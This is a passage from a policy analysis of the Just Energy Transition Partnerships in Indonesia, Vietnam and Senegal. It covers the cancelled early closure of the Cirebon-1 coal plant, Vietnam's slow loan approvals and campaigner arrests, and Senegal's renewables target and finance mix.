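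The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA) counted more than 31 GW of captive coal plants operating, under construction or planned, compared with an earlier secretariat estimate of about 28.6 GW. CREA's *Out of sight, out of control* (2026) projected that leaving captive coal out of closure targets would cause 27,000 additional deaths from air pollution. CREA's *No clear plan to rein in coal* (2025) criticised the partnership's latest progress report for lacking an enforceable commitment to phase these plants out.

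Indonesian financial rules may also help the captive fleet grow. Yustika and Iyer found that the country's green investment guidelines allow banks to finance new captive coal plants that power the processing of minerals considered critical to the energy transition. Muhammad counted 5 GW of captive coal plants under construction, more than seven times the capacity of Cirebon-1, the plant the partnership's backers had chosen to close first.

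### Who wrote and endorsed the plan

A secretariat in Jakarta coordinated the investment plan. Japan paid for the secretariat from 2023 to 2025 through the Asian Development Bank (ADB). Four working groups supplied the plan's content. The International Energy Agency led the group on technical analysis, the World Bank the one on policy, the ADB the one on finance, and the UN Development Programme the one on the effects on workers and communities.

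This arrangement gave Indonesia access to experienced analysts but concentrated several roles in the ADB. The bank supported the secretariat, led the group that matched projects with funding, and was negotiating its own loan to close a coal plant.

The secretariat needed three bodies to endorse its plan: the Indonesian government's energy transition task force, the steering committee for the ADB's coal-closure scheme in Indonesia, and the partners' group. Their approval did not make the plan binding. PLN kept its own ten-year business plan, which determines what it will build and buy, so a project could have the partnership's backing and still have no buyer for its electricity.

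Fabby Tumiwa, the head of IESR, said this happened on a large scale. In The Jakarta Post's *Canceled Cirebon-1 shutdown raises questions for JETP* (2025), he partly blamed the late publication of PLN's 2025–2034 plan for delays to solar, geothermal and coal-closure projects worth billions of dollars. *Indonesia's Just Energy Transition Partnership (JETP)*, a review of the first two years by the American energy research group RMI, also found gaps in coordination between the secretariat, the energy ministry and PLN.

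In January 2026, Germany and Indonesia replaced the secretariat with a German-funded delivery unit, according to the German-Indonesian Energy Hub's *Multilateral JETP*. The unit has offices inside the energy ministry and the coordinating ministry for economic affairs, which puts its staff closer to the officials who make the decisions. A foreign government still pays for the staff, and Germany's development agency administers the unit, which reports to both the Indonesian government and the partners.

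### How Cirebon-1 was meant to close

Cirebon-1 is a 660-megawatt (MW) coal plant on the coast of West Java. It opened in 2012 with a contract to supply PLN until July 2042. Its owners are the Japanese company Marubeni, two South Korean companies and Indonesia's Indika Energy. One of its main lenders was the state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation, so Japan had public money in the plant while it was helping to fund Indonesia's move away from coal.

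The ADB wanted to make Cirebon-1 the first closure under its Energy Transition Mechanism, a scheme it launched in 2021 to retire coal plants early with public and private money. The bank first planned to buy plants and shut them, but later decided that refinancing was simpler because the existing owners could stay.

The ADB and the plant's operator announced a preliminary agreement on 14 November 2022, the day before the partnership's declaration. According to *Indonesia, ADB launch first coal power plant retirement deal* (Inquirer Business, 2022), the ADB would arrange a new loan package of $250 million to $300 million at below-market interest. In return, the owners would close the plant 10 to 15 years before the end of its useful life. The ADB estimated that the early closure could avoid up to 30 million tonnes of emissions.

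The cheap loan was meant to make up for the profits the owners would lose. Suppose they expected to earn $50 million a year in the seven years after 2035. Those profits total $350 million, but because they are more than a decade away, they are worth only about $78 million at the start of 2024 at a discount rate of 10%. A $300 million loan with an interest rate four percentage points below the market would save the owners $12 million a year. If they repaid the principal after twelve years, the savings would be worth about $82 million at the start of 2024, slightly more than the lost profits.

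The numbers in this example are invented, but the ADB used the same principle. Early Warning System's *Cirebon Energy Transition Mechanism Pilot Project*, a summary of the bank's disclosure, describes a $125 million ADB loan within a $325 million project. The deal was meant to keep the present value of the owners' dividends the same. Once the shortened contract ended, the owners would have to stop burning coal permanently unless they captured the emissions. They would also have to agree with the bank on how to dismantle or convert the plant.

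The power company ACEN had already completed a deal of this kind in the Philippines in 2022, for a 246 MW plant that will now close by 2040, according to *Indonesia makes energy transition U-turn* (2025), an article in the financial news magazine IFR. The financing totalled about $295 million, much of it from Philippine banks and insurers, and ACEN put part of the money into renewable energy.

### From agreement to cancellation

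A year later, at the UN climate conference in Dubai, the ADB, PLN, Cirebon-1's operating company and Indonesia's sovereign wealth fund signed a non-binding agreement to end the plant's contract in December 2035, more than six years early. They were to complete the transaction in the first half of 2024, according to NS Energy's *ADB, Indonesia to retire 660MW coal plant almost seven years early*, but they missed that deadline.

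In December 2024 PLN's chief executive, Darmawan Prasodjo, told members of parliament that closing coal plants early must not cost the company or the government anything. He put the cost of retiring one plant at 30 trillion to 50 trillion rupiah ($1.9 billion to $3.1 billion) and said he would welcome investors willing to pay it, according to The Jakarta Post's *Early retirement of coal plants must be cost-neutral, PLN says* (2024).

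The government still officially supported the closure. Indonesia Business Post (2025) reported in February that the energy minister, Bahlil Lahadalia, had cited Cirebon-1 as evidence of Indonesia's commitment to net zero. He added that the country could retire all its coal plants if someone provided cheap finance. In April his ministry issued criteria for choosing which plants to close, but it soon ruled out paying for closures from the state budget or PLN's funds (Argus Media, *Indonesia's coal power phase-out hinges on funding*, 2025).

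On 3 December 2025 the Indonesian energy news service Petromindo reported that PLN had cancelled the plan. PLN insisted that the matter was still under review (Karyza 2025, *Govt backtracks on early retirement of Cirebon-1 coal plant*). Two days later the coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, confirmed the cancellation and said the ADB's money would go to closing an older plant instead (Purba 2025, *Airlangga confirms Cirebon-1 early retirement canceled, ADB funds to be shifted*).

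The reversal disappointed people living near Cirebon-1, some of whom blame the plant for harming their health and the local environment. AFP's *Indonesia coal plant closure U-turn sows energy transition doubts* (2026) quoted a mussel trader from a small fishing community beside the plant.

### Who would have borne the cost

Estimates of the cost differ widely, partly because they cover different things. The project cost in the table below comes from the Early Warning System. Mongabay, an environmental news site, reported the original plan for replacement power and the finance ministry's figure, and Karyza reported PLN's figure.

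| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ADB project disclosure | $325m | The closure project, including the ADB's $125m loan |
| Original replacement plan | Nearly $200m | Solar, wind and battery projects |
| Finance ministry, 2025 | $1.3bn | Replacing the plant's electricity with renewables, mostly subsidies |
| PLN, December 2025 | Rp60tn (about $3.8bn) | Payments to the owners for closing five years early |
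| PLN, December 2025 | Rp70tn (about $4.5bn) | Building renewable plants to replace the coal plant |

PLN's two figures total more than three times what the 2023 plan set aside for all early closures and coal-plant retrofits up to 2030. The figure for the owners is especially hard to reconcile with the ADB's scheme, which was meant to pay them the present value of their lost profits. PLN appears to have counted everything it would owe them under the contract, including money they would normally spend on running costs.

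Even so, PLN's figure looks high. It works out to about $760 million a year, or 13 US cents for every kilowatt-hour the plant could produce at full power all year. Coal power should cost less than that in a country that caps the price of coal for power stations.

Under the ADB's plan, the owners would have given up their contract from the end of 2035 in exchange for the cheap loan, so PLN should have owed them nothing for later years. PLN's estimate seems to be for breaking the contract without the refinancing. Perhaps negotiators had concluded that the loan would not satisfy the owners, but neither PLN nor Airlangga gave that as a reason.

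The replacement cost is a more serious difficulty. PLN said it would need 3,600 MW of solar panels, plus batteries, to replace 600 MW of coal power. That ratio is reasonable if the panels produce a sixth of their maximum output on average, but it assumes PLN must replace all of the plant's electricity. Java has had more generating capacity than it needs for years, according to Mongabay, so PLN might have managed with less, though demand could absorb the surplus by 2035.

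The finance ministry's lower estimate was still four times the size of the ADB's whole project. The refinancing protected the owners from a loss, but it left PLN or the government to pay for more expensive electricity after 2035. Both had refused to bear any cost, so the deal needed another source of money, probably a large grant. A sustainable finance banker told IFR it had been clear for a couple of years that the scheme would not work, because it had to pay for new renewable plants as well as a return for the coal plant's investors. Another said green investors were reluctant to join because some of their money would repay a coal plant's debts.

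### The government's reasons and its critics' explanation

Airlangga gave technical reasons for the cancellation. He said Cirebon-1 still had a long operating life and used supercritical technology, which burns coal at higher pressure and temperature and gets more electricity from each tonne. He argued that closing an older, dirtier plant would therefore do more for the environment.

The government knew the plant's age and technology when it backed the closure in 2022 and again in 2023, so these facts cannot explain why it changed its mind. A long remaining life is also the main reason to close a plant early, because each year the plant doesn't run avoids emissions, but it makes compensation more expensive. As one banker told IFR, a suitable plant can be neither too young nor too old, and only a few of Indonesia's qualify.

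Cost is a more convincing explanation, and the government and its critics partly agree on it. IESR's analysts accept that early closure is expensive but argue that Indonesia's own policies made it so. PLN signed contracts lasting up to 30 years, much longer than investors need to recover their money, and often has to pay for electricity it doesn't use. Coal miners must also sell to domestic power stations at fixed prices below the market level, which makes renewable electricity look expensive.

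A 2022 IESR study estimated that retiring PLN's coal plants in line with the Paris Agreement would cost $27.5 billion by 2050, but would save $34.8 billion in coal subsidies and $61.3 billion in health costs. By these estimates, retiring the plants would benefit the country as a whole, but it wouldn't solve PLN's problem, since most of the savings would go to the public and the health system rather than to PLN.

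Tata Mustasya, who runs the Indonesian non-profit SUSTAIN, emphasized politics more, telling Mongabay that some energy policymakers also have interests in private power plants. Indonesia passed a law in 2021 allowing a carbon tax, which would have reduced the value of coal plants and made them cheaper to close. The government planned to start collecting the tax in April 2022 but has repeatedly postponed it.

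This may well explain why coal remains so profitable in Indonesia. It explains the cancelled closure of Cirebon-1 less well, because the plant's owners were mostly foreign companies whose profits the deal would have protected. An ADB official said in 2022 that the operating company wanted an active role in the transition.

Tata also described a deadlock in which Indonesia was waiting for foreign funds before it would act, while the partners and development banks expected Indonesia to contribute some money itself. The partnership's investment plan had listed PLN's long-term financial health among its principles, and PLN took that principle to an extreme by demanding cost-free closures. The partners had signed up to a closure policy without settling who would pay for the electricity afterwards.

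### The search for another plant

On 3 February 2026 the energy ministry said it had identified 15 coal plants that might be closed instead of Cirebon-1, according to Petromindo's *Ministry identifies 15 coal power plants to replace Cirebon-1*. It had not chosen one, and the government does not appear to have named one since.

The deputy energy minister, Yuliot Tanjung, added that new power plants of the same capacity must be ready before any old plant closes. The South African unions asked for something similar after Komati, though they wanted replacement jobs rather than electricity. Yuliot's condition means that someone has to pay for the new plant years before the old one stops running.

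An older plant might have closed soon anyway. PLN now favours what it calls a "phase-down", in which plants close only when their contracts end. In the week of the cancellation, President Prabowo Subianto's energy envoy, Hashim Djojohadikusumo, said that Indonesia would not phase out coal.

The partnership's secretariat also replaced the investment category for early retirement of coal plants with one for "repurposing" them in its 2025 progress report, as CREA (2025) pointed out. It added a category for energy efficiency and electrification.

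### What the lenders have approved

The total offer rose slightly even after the United States withdrew. By September 2025 it stood at $21.4 billion, according to Yustika and Iyer, with $11.4 billion from the partners and $10 billion from private banks. The Jakarta Post's *JETP waits for takeoff* (2025) reported that lenders had approved only $2.85 billion by that month and that another $6.2 billion was awaiting approval.

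On 5 December, the day he confirmed that Cirebon-1's closure had been cancelled, Airlangga said the partnership had mobilised $3.1 billion, according to VOI's *Realization Of JETP Funding Reaches 3.1 Billion US Dollars In Indonesia*. The breakdown below, from German-Indonesian Energy Hub's *Delivery of JETP Funding Commitments (IPG & Private Sector)* (2026), adds up to the same amount. It is current as of January 2026 and uses exchange rates from late November 2025.

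| Type of finance | Approved | Still in process |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and equity for broad programmes | $870.2m (5 programmes) | Included in the next row |
| Loans and equity for specific projects | $2.0bn (4 projects) | $4.8bn–5.5bn (20 loans or investments) |
| Grants and technical assistance | $206.6m (44 grants) | $90.3m (9 grants) |
| Guarantees | None | $1.0bn (1 guarantee) |

Grants make up about 7% of the approved money and average less than $5 million each. Though small, they matter because they pay for feasibility studies and worker retraining. Yustika and Iyer calculated that grants came to $295 million, only 2.6% of the partners' public pledge. That total is close to the sum of approved and unapproved grants in the table.

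The British guarantee backs World Bank lending. Britain, Indonesia and the World Bank have signed a letter of intent that makes it available, so the next step is to find loans for it to cover.

Germany's contribution follows the pattern seen in South Africa, where policy loans moved faster than projects. Its approved lending includes three loans totalling €563.9 million, one of them a policy loan and the other two paid out as the borrower achieves agreed results. Most of its loans for physical infrastructure, including two pumped-storage hydropower plants at €400 million each, were still in process in January 2026. Germany also counts a €30 million grant to a trust fund for the ADB's coal-closure scheme, according to the International Climate Initiative's *Energy Transition Mechanism Partnership Trust Fund (ETMPTF)*. The grant runs until 2047 and still counts towards Germany's contribution,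 although the scheme's first planned closure in Indonesia was cancelled.

Tumiwa objected that the first approvals went mainly to projects PLN already had, along with some private rooftop solar. The approved money also supports Jakarta's metro. He accepted the case for electric transport but said the goal should be to run it on renewable electricity. For now the trains will run largely on coal power, since coal still generates 68% of Indonesia's electricity.

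The figures became more confusing in 2026. The Coordinating Ministry for Economic Affairs' *Pencapaian Proyek JETP 2026 Perkuat Arah Transisi Energi dan Ketahanan Energi Nasional* (2026) reports that Airlangga attended a ceremony on 5 February for two German-backed programmes. One is for the power grid on Sulawesi, an island with many nickel smelters, and a better grid could eventually give them an alternative to captive coal. Petromindo's *Indonesia secures additional $400 million for JETP projects* reported that about $3.1 billion of the partnership's money had been "utilised" by then.

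Five days later Airlangga said that Indonesia had utilised about $3.5 billion. Antara, the state news agency, reported that this total included money from the Asia Zero Emission Community, a separate Japanese-led scheme with an allocation of $500 million. It is unclear how much of the increase came from the Japanese scheme and how much from the new German commitments. VietnamPlus' *Indonesia disburses 3.5 billion USD from international funds for green economy projects* described the utilised sum as money already paid out.

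"Utilised" probably means approved, because the $3.1 billion that Indonesia had supposedly utilised in early February equalled the total for approved loans and grants. Some of those loans pay out only as the borrower meets its targets, so actual payments must be lower, perhaps much lower.

The latest figure dates from August 2026, when Airlangga said that Indonesia had utilised $3.93 billion, about 18% of the offer. He spoke around the time of a visit by the German development minister, Reem Alabali-Radovan, planned for 18 to 20 August (German Embassy Jakarta, *Visit of German Federal Minister Radovan signals strong commitment*, 2026). Investortrust's *Why Bottlenecks and Fiscal Realism Are Slowing a Landmark $21.4 Billion Clean* (2026) described the $3.93 billion as "drawn down", but Airlangga said "utilised", as in February. If this figure and the one from September 2025 both measure approvals,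 lenders approved about $1.1 billion in eleven months. At that pace they would need almost 15 more years to approve the rest, while the 2022 statement allowed three to five years in total.

Airlangga blamed the slow pace mainly on power purchase agreements, the long-term contracts under which PLN buys electricity. A solar developer needs such a contract before a bank will lend, and PLN is in effect the only buyer. But PLN has already committed to pay for coal power that Java doesn't always need, in some cases into the 2040s. These commitments made Cirebon-1 expensive to close, and they also give PLN little reason to sign new contracts for renewable power.

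## Vietnam: slow approvals and the first loans

Vietnam signed its declaration a month after Indonesia but did not get a loan agreement until May 2025, twenty-nine months later. The delay came largely from the rules a Vietnamese ministry or state company has to follow before it can borrow abroad. This obstacle came earlier in the process than Indonesia's main difficulty, which was old contracts for coal power.

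### The 2022 targets

The partnership announced $15.5 billion for Vietnam, half from the partners and half from private banks working through GFANZ, an alliance that later began to break up. Vietnam accepted three main targets for its power sector. The UK government published the declaration, which includes both the targets and the Vietnamese plans they were meant to improve on.

| Measure | Vietnam's existing plan | Target for 2030 |
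|---|---|---|
| Peak emissions from electricity | 240 million tonnes, by 2035 | No more than 170 million tonnes |
| Peak coal capacity | 37 GW | 30.2 GW |
| Renewable share of electricity | 36% | At least 47% |

The emissions ceiling is 29% below the old plan and takes effect five years sooner. The coal target mostly concerns plants not yet built, and dropping a planned plant is usually cheaper than closing a working one like Cirebon-1. Vietnam also agreed to negotiate the closure of old, inefficient coal plants, but the declaration sets no number or date. The renewables target includes hydropower, which already supplied a large share of the country's electricity.

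Vietnam accepted the emissions and renewables targets on the understanding that international support would make them possible. If the money comes late, it can argue that it no longer has to meet them. The governments also planned a review every two years, at which they could adjust the targets. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *JETP Vietnam Energy Transition with Political Costs* (2024) pointed out that under Vietnam's own power plan, the country would still rely heavily on coal and gas in 2030.

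### What the 2023 plan added

The prime minister, Pham Minh Chinh, launched the Resource Mobilisation Plan at the UN climate conference in Dubai in December 2023. The plan showed for the first time what kinds of finance made up the public half of the offer, which had grown to about $8.1 billion. The amounts below come from Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam's Just Energy Transition Partnership Resource Mobilization Plan Unpacked*, and the percentages are shares of the total.

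| Type of finance | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grants and technical assistance | $322m | 4% |
| Concessional loans to the state or with its guarantee | $2,185m | 27% |
| Concessional loans without state backing | $528m | 7% |
| Commercial loans from development finance institutions | $4,229m | 52% |
| Equity | $310m | 4% |
| Guarantees | $240m | 3% |
| Not yet decided | $264m | 3% |

More than half of the public money was commercial lending. The campaign group International Rivers argued in 2024 that offering mostly market-rate loans instead of grants contradicted the "just" in the partnership's name, because Vietnam would have to take on large debts to pay for the transition. The partners had promised only to charge less than private investors, which public lenders can do even on commercial loans.

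Vietnam had little freedom in using the grants. According to Climate Policy Initiative, a research group, the funders had already earmarked $240 million of them, which left $82 million, about 1% of the public offer, for Vietnam and the partners to direct. The funders had also set aside about €600 million in concessional loans for a single hydropower project, Bac Ai.

When the United States withdrew in March 2025, Vietnam lost a pledge of $1.05 billion, 13% of the public total. But $950 million of that was commercial loans and only $50 million was grants, so the withdrawal reduced the cheapest financing on offer by much less.

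Climate Policy Initiative counted 37 projects in the plan that came from existing national plans and another 181 proposals, while Vietnamese officials spoke of 273 electricity projects. The partners picked eight for early support.

### Borrowing through the state

In October 2024 a deputy finance minister, Vo Thanh Hung, told Norway's ambassador that Vietnam had not yet received any loans from the partnership. Hung also asked for more flexible loans, Tri Duc reported in *Vietnam yet to receive anything from $15.5-bln energy transition initiative JETP* (2024). The same day, the prime minister told government agencies to improve their work on the partnership.

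Foreign loans can reach a Vietnamese power project in several ways. The state can borrow the money and lend it to the company building the project, which is known as on-lending. The company can also borrow in its own name, with or without a state guarantee. Under on-lending or a guarantee, the state has to repay the debt if the company cannot. Such debt therefore falls under Vietnam's controls on public and foreign borrowing, and the central government has to approve it.

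These controls limit how much taxpayers owe in foreign currency and stop a state company from passing the cost of a bad project to the budget. The partners accepted them in the declaration, which refers twice to Vietnam's "national framework of public debt and external debt management". But more than a quarter of the public offer required the state to borrow or give a guarantee, so a large part of the cheap money had to go through the slowest approval process.

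The first loan avoided that channel. France made it to a subsidiary of Vietnam Electricity (EVN), the state power company. Almost all of the $525 million France had offered was concessional lending that required no state backing.

Changes in the government caused further delay. Tri Duc (2025) reported in *$15.5 bln Just Energy Transition Partnership picks 8 projects in Vietnam* that by February 2025 the partnership had selected eight projects but paid out nothing. An official at the Ministry of Industry and Trade said that work would continue once the government finished streamlining its ministries. More than two years after the signing, she still listed completing the partnership's governing body as a key task.

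The industry ministry then took over running the partnership's secretariat day to day. Officials from six other ministries and the central bank attended the secretariat's meeting in July 2025. A project the industry ministry supported could still need agreement from several of these bodies.

### Three loans and the route to Bac Ai

On 26 May 2025 EVN's transmission subsidiary signed a €67 million credit agreement with France's development agency, in the presence of the French and Vietnamese presidents. The money is for high-voltage lines and substations in two southern provinces, Binh Duong and Dong Nai, according to *EU and UK welcome Viet Nam JETP progress* (2025), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). A month later EVN borrowed €65 million from the German development bank KfW to add 200 MW to the Tri An hydropower plant.

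The third loan package, for Bac Ai, is far larger and took longer. Bac Ai, a 1,200 MW plant on the south-central coast, will be Vietnam's first pumped-storage plant. It will pump water uphill when electricity is plentiful and release it through turbines when demand peaks. It will use more electricity than it returns, but it will store surplus solar and wind power for the evening.

The project moved from list to loan in these steps:

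- **December 2023:** The investment plan lists Bac Ai as a priority, with about €600 million of concessional loans reserved for it.
- **February 2025:** Construction begins, according to the European Commission's *Vietnam Just Energy Transition Partnership*.
- **May 2025:** EVN signs a memorandum with six public lenders from France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the EU for up to €480 million. The EU adds €10 million for technical assistance.
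- **July 2025:** The partners announce that EVN and the lenders have agreed on terms and conditions.
- **October 2025:** The EU announces a €430 million package for the plant. The loan itself is still "in final negotiations", according to EEAS's *High-level JETP meeting takes place* (2025).
- **March 2026:** EVN and French partners present two loan agreements of €76 million each, out of six planned, as Energy Global (2026) reported.

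The project took more than two years to reach its first loan agreements, even though it had money set aside, a state-owned developer and six willing lenders. The two agreements cover about a third of the €480 million.

One reason may be that a pumped-storage plant needs an unusual payment system. It earns money by moving electricity from one time of day to another, and lenders want to know how much it will earn. In 2025 the industry ministry issued a method for setting the price of this service, one of the reforms listed in *Vietnam Climate Policy-Based Finance (CPBF) Green Growth and Just Energy Transition* (2026), a document from the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a multilateral lender based in Beijing.

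EVN started building Bac Ai three months before it signed the memorandum, so it may have been willing to build the plant without the partners. But it had known since 2023 that they had reserved cheap loans for the plant, and may have started because it expected to get them.

None of the three projects with loans closes a coal plant or builds a wind or solar farm, but they could reduce coal use indirectly. Stephan Opitz, a KfW board member, said the enlarged Tri An plant would supply electricity at peak times, which coal and gas plants had mostly done. The partnership's list also includes a small wind farm without a loan, the 48 MW second phase of a project off Tra Vinh province. It had approval and was due to go to tender in mid-2025.

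### The $7 billion that Vietnam had not raised

On 8 July 2025 the secretariat met the partners in Hanoi to review progress. The state news agency's report, VietnamPlus' *Vietnam mobilises over 7 billion USD for just energy transition*, opened with the claim in its headline, but later said that three projects had secured funding and that all 24 projects on the list would need an estimated $7.04 billion.

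The official account confirms the second reading. According to EEAS's *Viet Nam promotes the Just Energy Transition Projects*, the seven original projects still on the list and 17 new ones had "total investment needs" of $7.04 billion, of which the new projects accounted for $5.52 billion. The new projects had passed only an initial screening for fit with the partnership's general principles, and no lender had agreed to finance them.

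The three loans announced at the meeting came to €612 million (roughly $710 million), so the headline overstated the money raised about tenfold. Even that total included the full €480 million for Bac Ai, which was still under negotiation three months later. EVN and its subsidiary had signed agreements for the other €132 million (about $154 million), but loans are paid out only after signing.

Officials use "mobilise" for both seeking money and obtaining it, which makes it easy to mistake the funding that projects need for money raised. The size of the project list is also a poor measure of progress. By October 2025 the list had grown to 44 projects needing more than $10 billion, about $3 billion more than in July. The secretariat had received 45 proposals, and the partners had agreed that 37 of them qualified.

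Repeated announcements for a single project can also inflate the total. Those made for the Bac Ai plant in May, July and October 2025 add up to about €1.4 billion, though the plant had been offered €480 million. The EU's October package was probably mostly the same money announced earlier.

The official sources also contain smaller discrepancies. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) supports the secretariat's work, but its *Viet Nam’s Just Energy Transition Stands at A Defining Moment* attributes the $7 billion to 17 projects instead of 24. In October the EEAS valued the Tri An loan at $93 million. At the exchange rate it used for the other two loans, that is about €80 million, or €15 million more than KfW agreed in June to lend.

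### New rules for foreign loans

The government began to change its borrowing rules in September 2025 with Decree 242, which updated the framework for official development assistance (ODA), the grants and cheap loans that rich states give as aid. The finance ministry told the partners that the decree was meant to make it easier to use these loans for the partnership's projects.

The National Assembly went further when it revised the public debt law. According to AIIB, the revision simplifies procedures, lets lower levels of government make more decisions and makes state-owned companies eligible for ODA loans. The last change is especially relevant to the partnership because EVN and its subsidiary are the borrowers for all three of the first projects.

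The reforms may not be complete. AIIB's June 2026 document lists another decree on managing ODA loans and one covering on-lending, without an official number for either, which suggests that the government had not yet issued them. It also warns that Vietnam is changing its rules much faster than its institutions can learn to apply and enforce them.

On 23 March 2026 the prime minister approved Decision 458, an updated implementation plan for the partnership. Ngoc Lan (2026), in *For effective energy transition*, wrote that it focused on working with international partners to raise money for projects. It renewed ministries' mandate, but the lenders still had to agree to each loan. Around that time, Dao Duy Anh, an official at the industry ministry, said that only three projects had received funding, totalling just over $700 million. That is about 9% of the $7.75 billion in public money promised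 in 2022.

Opitz suggested that Vietnam could also use policy loans, which had moved faster than project loans in South Africa and Indonesia. AIIB's document describes such a programme for Vietnam, with 14 reforms including the new debt law, a carbon market and easier rules for rooftop solar panels. Eight of the 14 already had official numbers by June 2026, so Vietnam had adopted them before the document appeared. A lender could quickly pay out a loan for completed reforms, but it would be hard to show that the loan had caused them.

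### The arrests

In the declaration, Vietnam and the partners agreed that a just transition required regular consultation with the media, NGOs and others. Less than six months later, Vietnamese police detained Hoang Thi Minh Hong, a well-known climate campaigner. In September 2023 a court sentenced her to three years in prison for tax evasion. That month the police also arrested Ngo Thi To Nhien, who ran an energy policy think tank and had worked on plans to carry out the partnership. They accused her of appropriating official documents.

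Some partner governments, including the United States, publicly expressed concern about the crackdown but did not make their finance conditional on the prisoners' release. In December 2023, less than three months after Nhien's arrest, the partners endorsed Vietnam's investment plan, the EEAS reported at the plan's launch.

The declaration gave the partners little to enforce. Its review every two years covers the main targets, the partners' support and reforms to attract investment, but not consultation. The partners could still have delayed endorsing the plan, since the declaration required Vietnam to present it to them for approval. A delay would also have held up the energy projects and might have ended the partnership.

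Campaigners saw the arrests as a direct threat to the partnership. Guneet Kaur of International Rivers said the persecution of climate leaders and energy experts amounted to a crackdown on public participation in it, according to The Diplomat's *Vietnam's Just Energy Transition* (2025). Harris (2024) made a similar argument in *Vietnam's targeted attacks on climate leaders limit participation by civil society*. Project88, which monitors human rights in Vietnam, blamed both repression and inadequate foreign funding for the partnership's failure to deliver, according to Radio Free Asia's *Vietnam’s clean energy transition is failing, pressure group says*.

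The arrests probably explain little of the delay in lending. The borrowing rules and the government's reorganisation explain it more directly. The arrests are more likely to have discouraged scrutiny, because independent experts who saw what happened to Nhien have good reason to avoid criticising an official energy plan. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, also has a seat on the partnership's secretariat. In South Africa, by contrast, an official commission published a critical assessment of the government's plan, and community complaints about Komati reached parliament.

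### Where the projects stood in late 2026

By September 2026 the list had grown to 48 projects needing more than $11 billion, twice as many projects as in July 2025. Vietnam Investment Review's *Bankability remains hurdle for Vietnam's JETP projects* (2026) reported a UNDP adviser's judgement that few of them had obtained financing. The new borrowing rules had not produced a surge of loans, but they had been in force for at most a year and may yet help.

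A month later, International Rivers' *New report* (2026) announced the results of several years of monitoring with the Vietnam Climate Defenders Coalition. It found "a promising foundation but critically insufficient progress" on justice, financing and public participation, and calculated that the $15.5 billion would cover about 11% of what Vietnam needs. The project figures support its finding on finance. On justice, AIIB, a lender, reached the compatible conclusion that Vietnam has labour laws and social protection but no complete system for helping people who lose out from the move to cleaner power.

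Vietnam has done more to expand renewable energy on its own than through the partnership. Ngoc Lan reported that the country had about 23 GW of renewable capacity at the end of 2024, after one of the fastest expansions in the world. The partnership's loans cannot have paid for any of it, because the first loan agreement came five months later. Coal still supplied about half of Vietnam's electricity in 2024.

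One remaining obstacle is that many projects on the list are not bankable as designed, meaning that a lender cannot expect their income to repay the loan. Alice Carr of GFANZ suggested some could become viable if their developers sold electricity directly to large customers under long contracts, or received support for feasibility studies that meet international standards. The partnership has about $300 million for technical assistance that could fund such work, but Carr said Vietnam was not yet using it effectively.

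## Senegal: renewable energy money for a new gas producer

Senegal had very little coal power to give up when it signed its partnership in June 2023. The Heinrich Böll Foundation (2024) noted that Senegal, unlike the other host countries, was neither a major coal user nor a major polluter. Most of its power stations burn heavy fuel oil, and about 2.8 million people, 16% of the population, had no electricity in 2024. Senegal began producing offshore oil in June 2024, and gas followed.

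The partners were therefore trying to influence what a growing country would build next. *Gerechte Energiewende in Senegal* (2026), a policy brief from the left-wing German Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, describes the aim as preventing or slowing the expansion of fossil fuels more than ending their use.

### A target that leaves room for more fossil power

Senegal promised that renewables would make up 40% of its installed capacity by 2030. Some accounts, including one from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) and the foundation's own brief, wrongly give the target as 40% of electricity generated, which would be much harder to reach. The government's investment plan, *Plan d'Investissement de la Transition Energétique du Sénégal* (2025), by the consultancy ENERCAP, confirms that the target refers to capacity. ENERCAP also set out how the power system might grow.

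| | 2024 | 2030, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuel plants | 1,421 MW | 2,230 MW |
| Renewable plants | 529 MW | 1,759 MW |
| Renewable share of capacity | 27% | 44% |

On this path, Senegal would beat its target even though its fossil capacity grew by 57%. If the renewable plants ran at 25% of full power on average and the fossil plants at 50%, for example, renewables would supply only about 28% of the electricity.

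The path also depends on 700 MW of solar power that had no funding when ENERCAP wrote the plan. Without it, the renewable share in 2030 would be about 32%, hardly more than the 31% that then-president Macky Sall claimed at the launch, according to Bizcommunity's *Senegal seals €2.5bn green energy deal with richer nations*. ENERCAP's figure for 2024 is lower than Sall's, either because the two counted differently or because fossil capacity had grown faster in the meantime.

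### Gas outside the partnership

Senegal can keep building gas plants, but not with partnership money. The government regards gas as a transition fuel and wants to convert oil-fired power stations to domestic gas, which would cut both fuel costs and emissions.

Senegal may not have enough gas to replace the oil in its power plants. According to ENERCAP, about 90% of the output of the first large field, Grand Tortue Ahmeyim, will be shipped abroad as liquefied gas. About 5% could reach Senegal once someone builds the pipelines, enough to run a plant of 200 to 250 MW around the clock. Senegal has about 840 MW of oil-fired plants that could in theory burn gas. A second field, Yakaar Teranga, could supply more, but the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation reports that the project has stalled.

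The foundation also argues that the state currently spends more on its fossil strategy than it earns from it. The state holds only small stakes in the producing fields, and the national oil company is due to receive more than €100 million for exploration. AllAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026), an article from the Dakar newspaper Le Soleil, warned that temporary reliance on gas could become lasting dependence on fossil fuels.

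The ban on using partnership money for gas does little to prevent this. If the partners pay for a solar plant that Senegal would have built anyway, the government can spend its own money on a gas plant instead. Its debts limit such spending for now, but foreign investors could still pay for gas.

### The make-up of the €2.5 billion

According to the investment plan, governments and EU institutions provide 48.5% of the finance on offer, and multilateral development banks provide 39.4%.

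| Type of finance | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concessional loans | €1,743m | 69.7% |
| Equity | €302m | 12.1% |
| Guarantees | €250m | 10% |
| Grants | €148m | 5.9% |
| Market-rate loans | €46m | 1.8% |
| Technical assistance | €12m | 0.5% |

Senegal thus received a better mix of finance than Vietnam, where more than half of the public money was commercial lending. Senegal's grant share was also higher than Vietnam's or Indonesia's.

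The grants are still too small to pay for the early closure of Senegal's only coal-fired power station, at Sendou. ENERCAP put the cost at €212 million, including €200 million in compensation, and recommended finding grants to cover it. The partnership's grants and technical assistance total €160 million. The plan ranks the closure seventh among its nine investment priorities.

The concessional loans would also run out quickly. The plan's eleven proposed "quick win" projects, including three 100 MW solar plants with batteries, would use €1,816 million in concessional loans, €73 million more than the partners offered. They would use only €8.3 million in grants.

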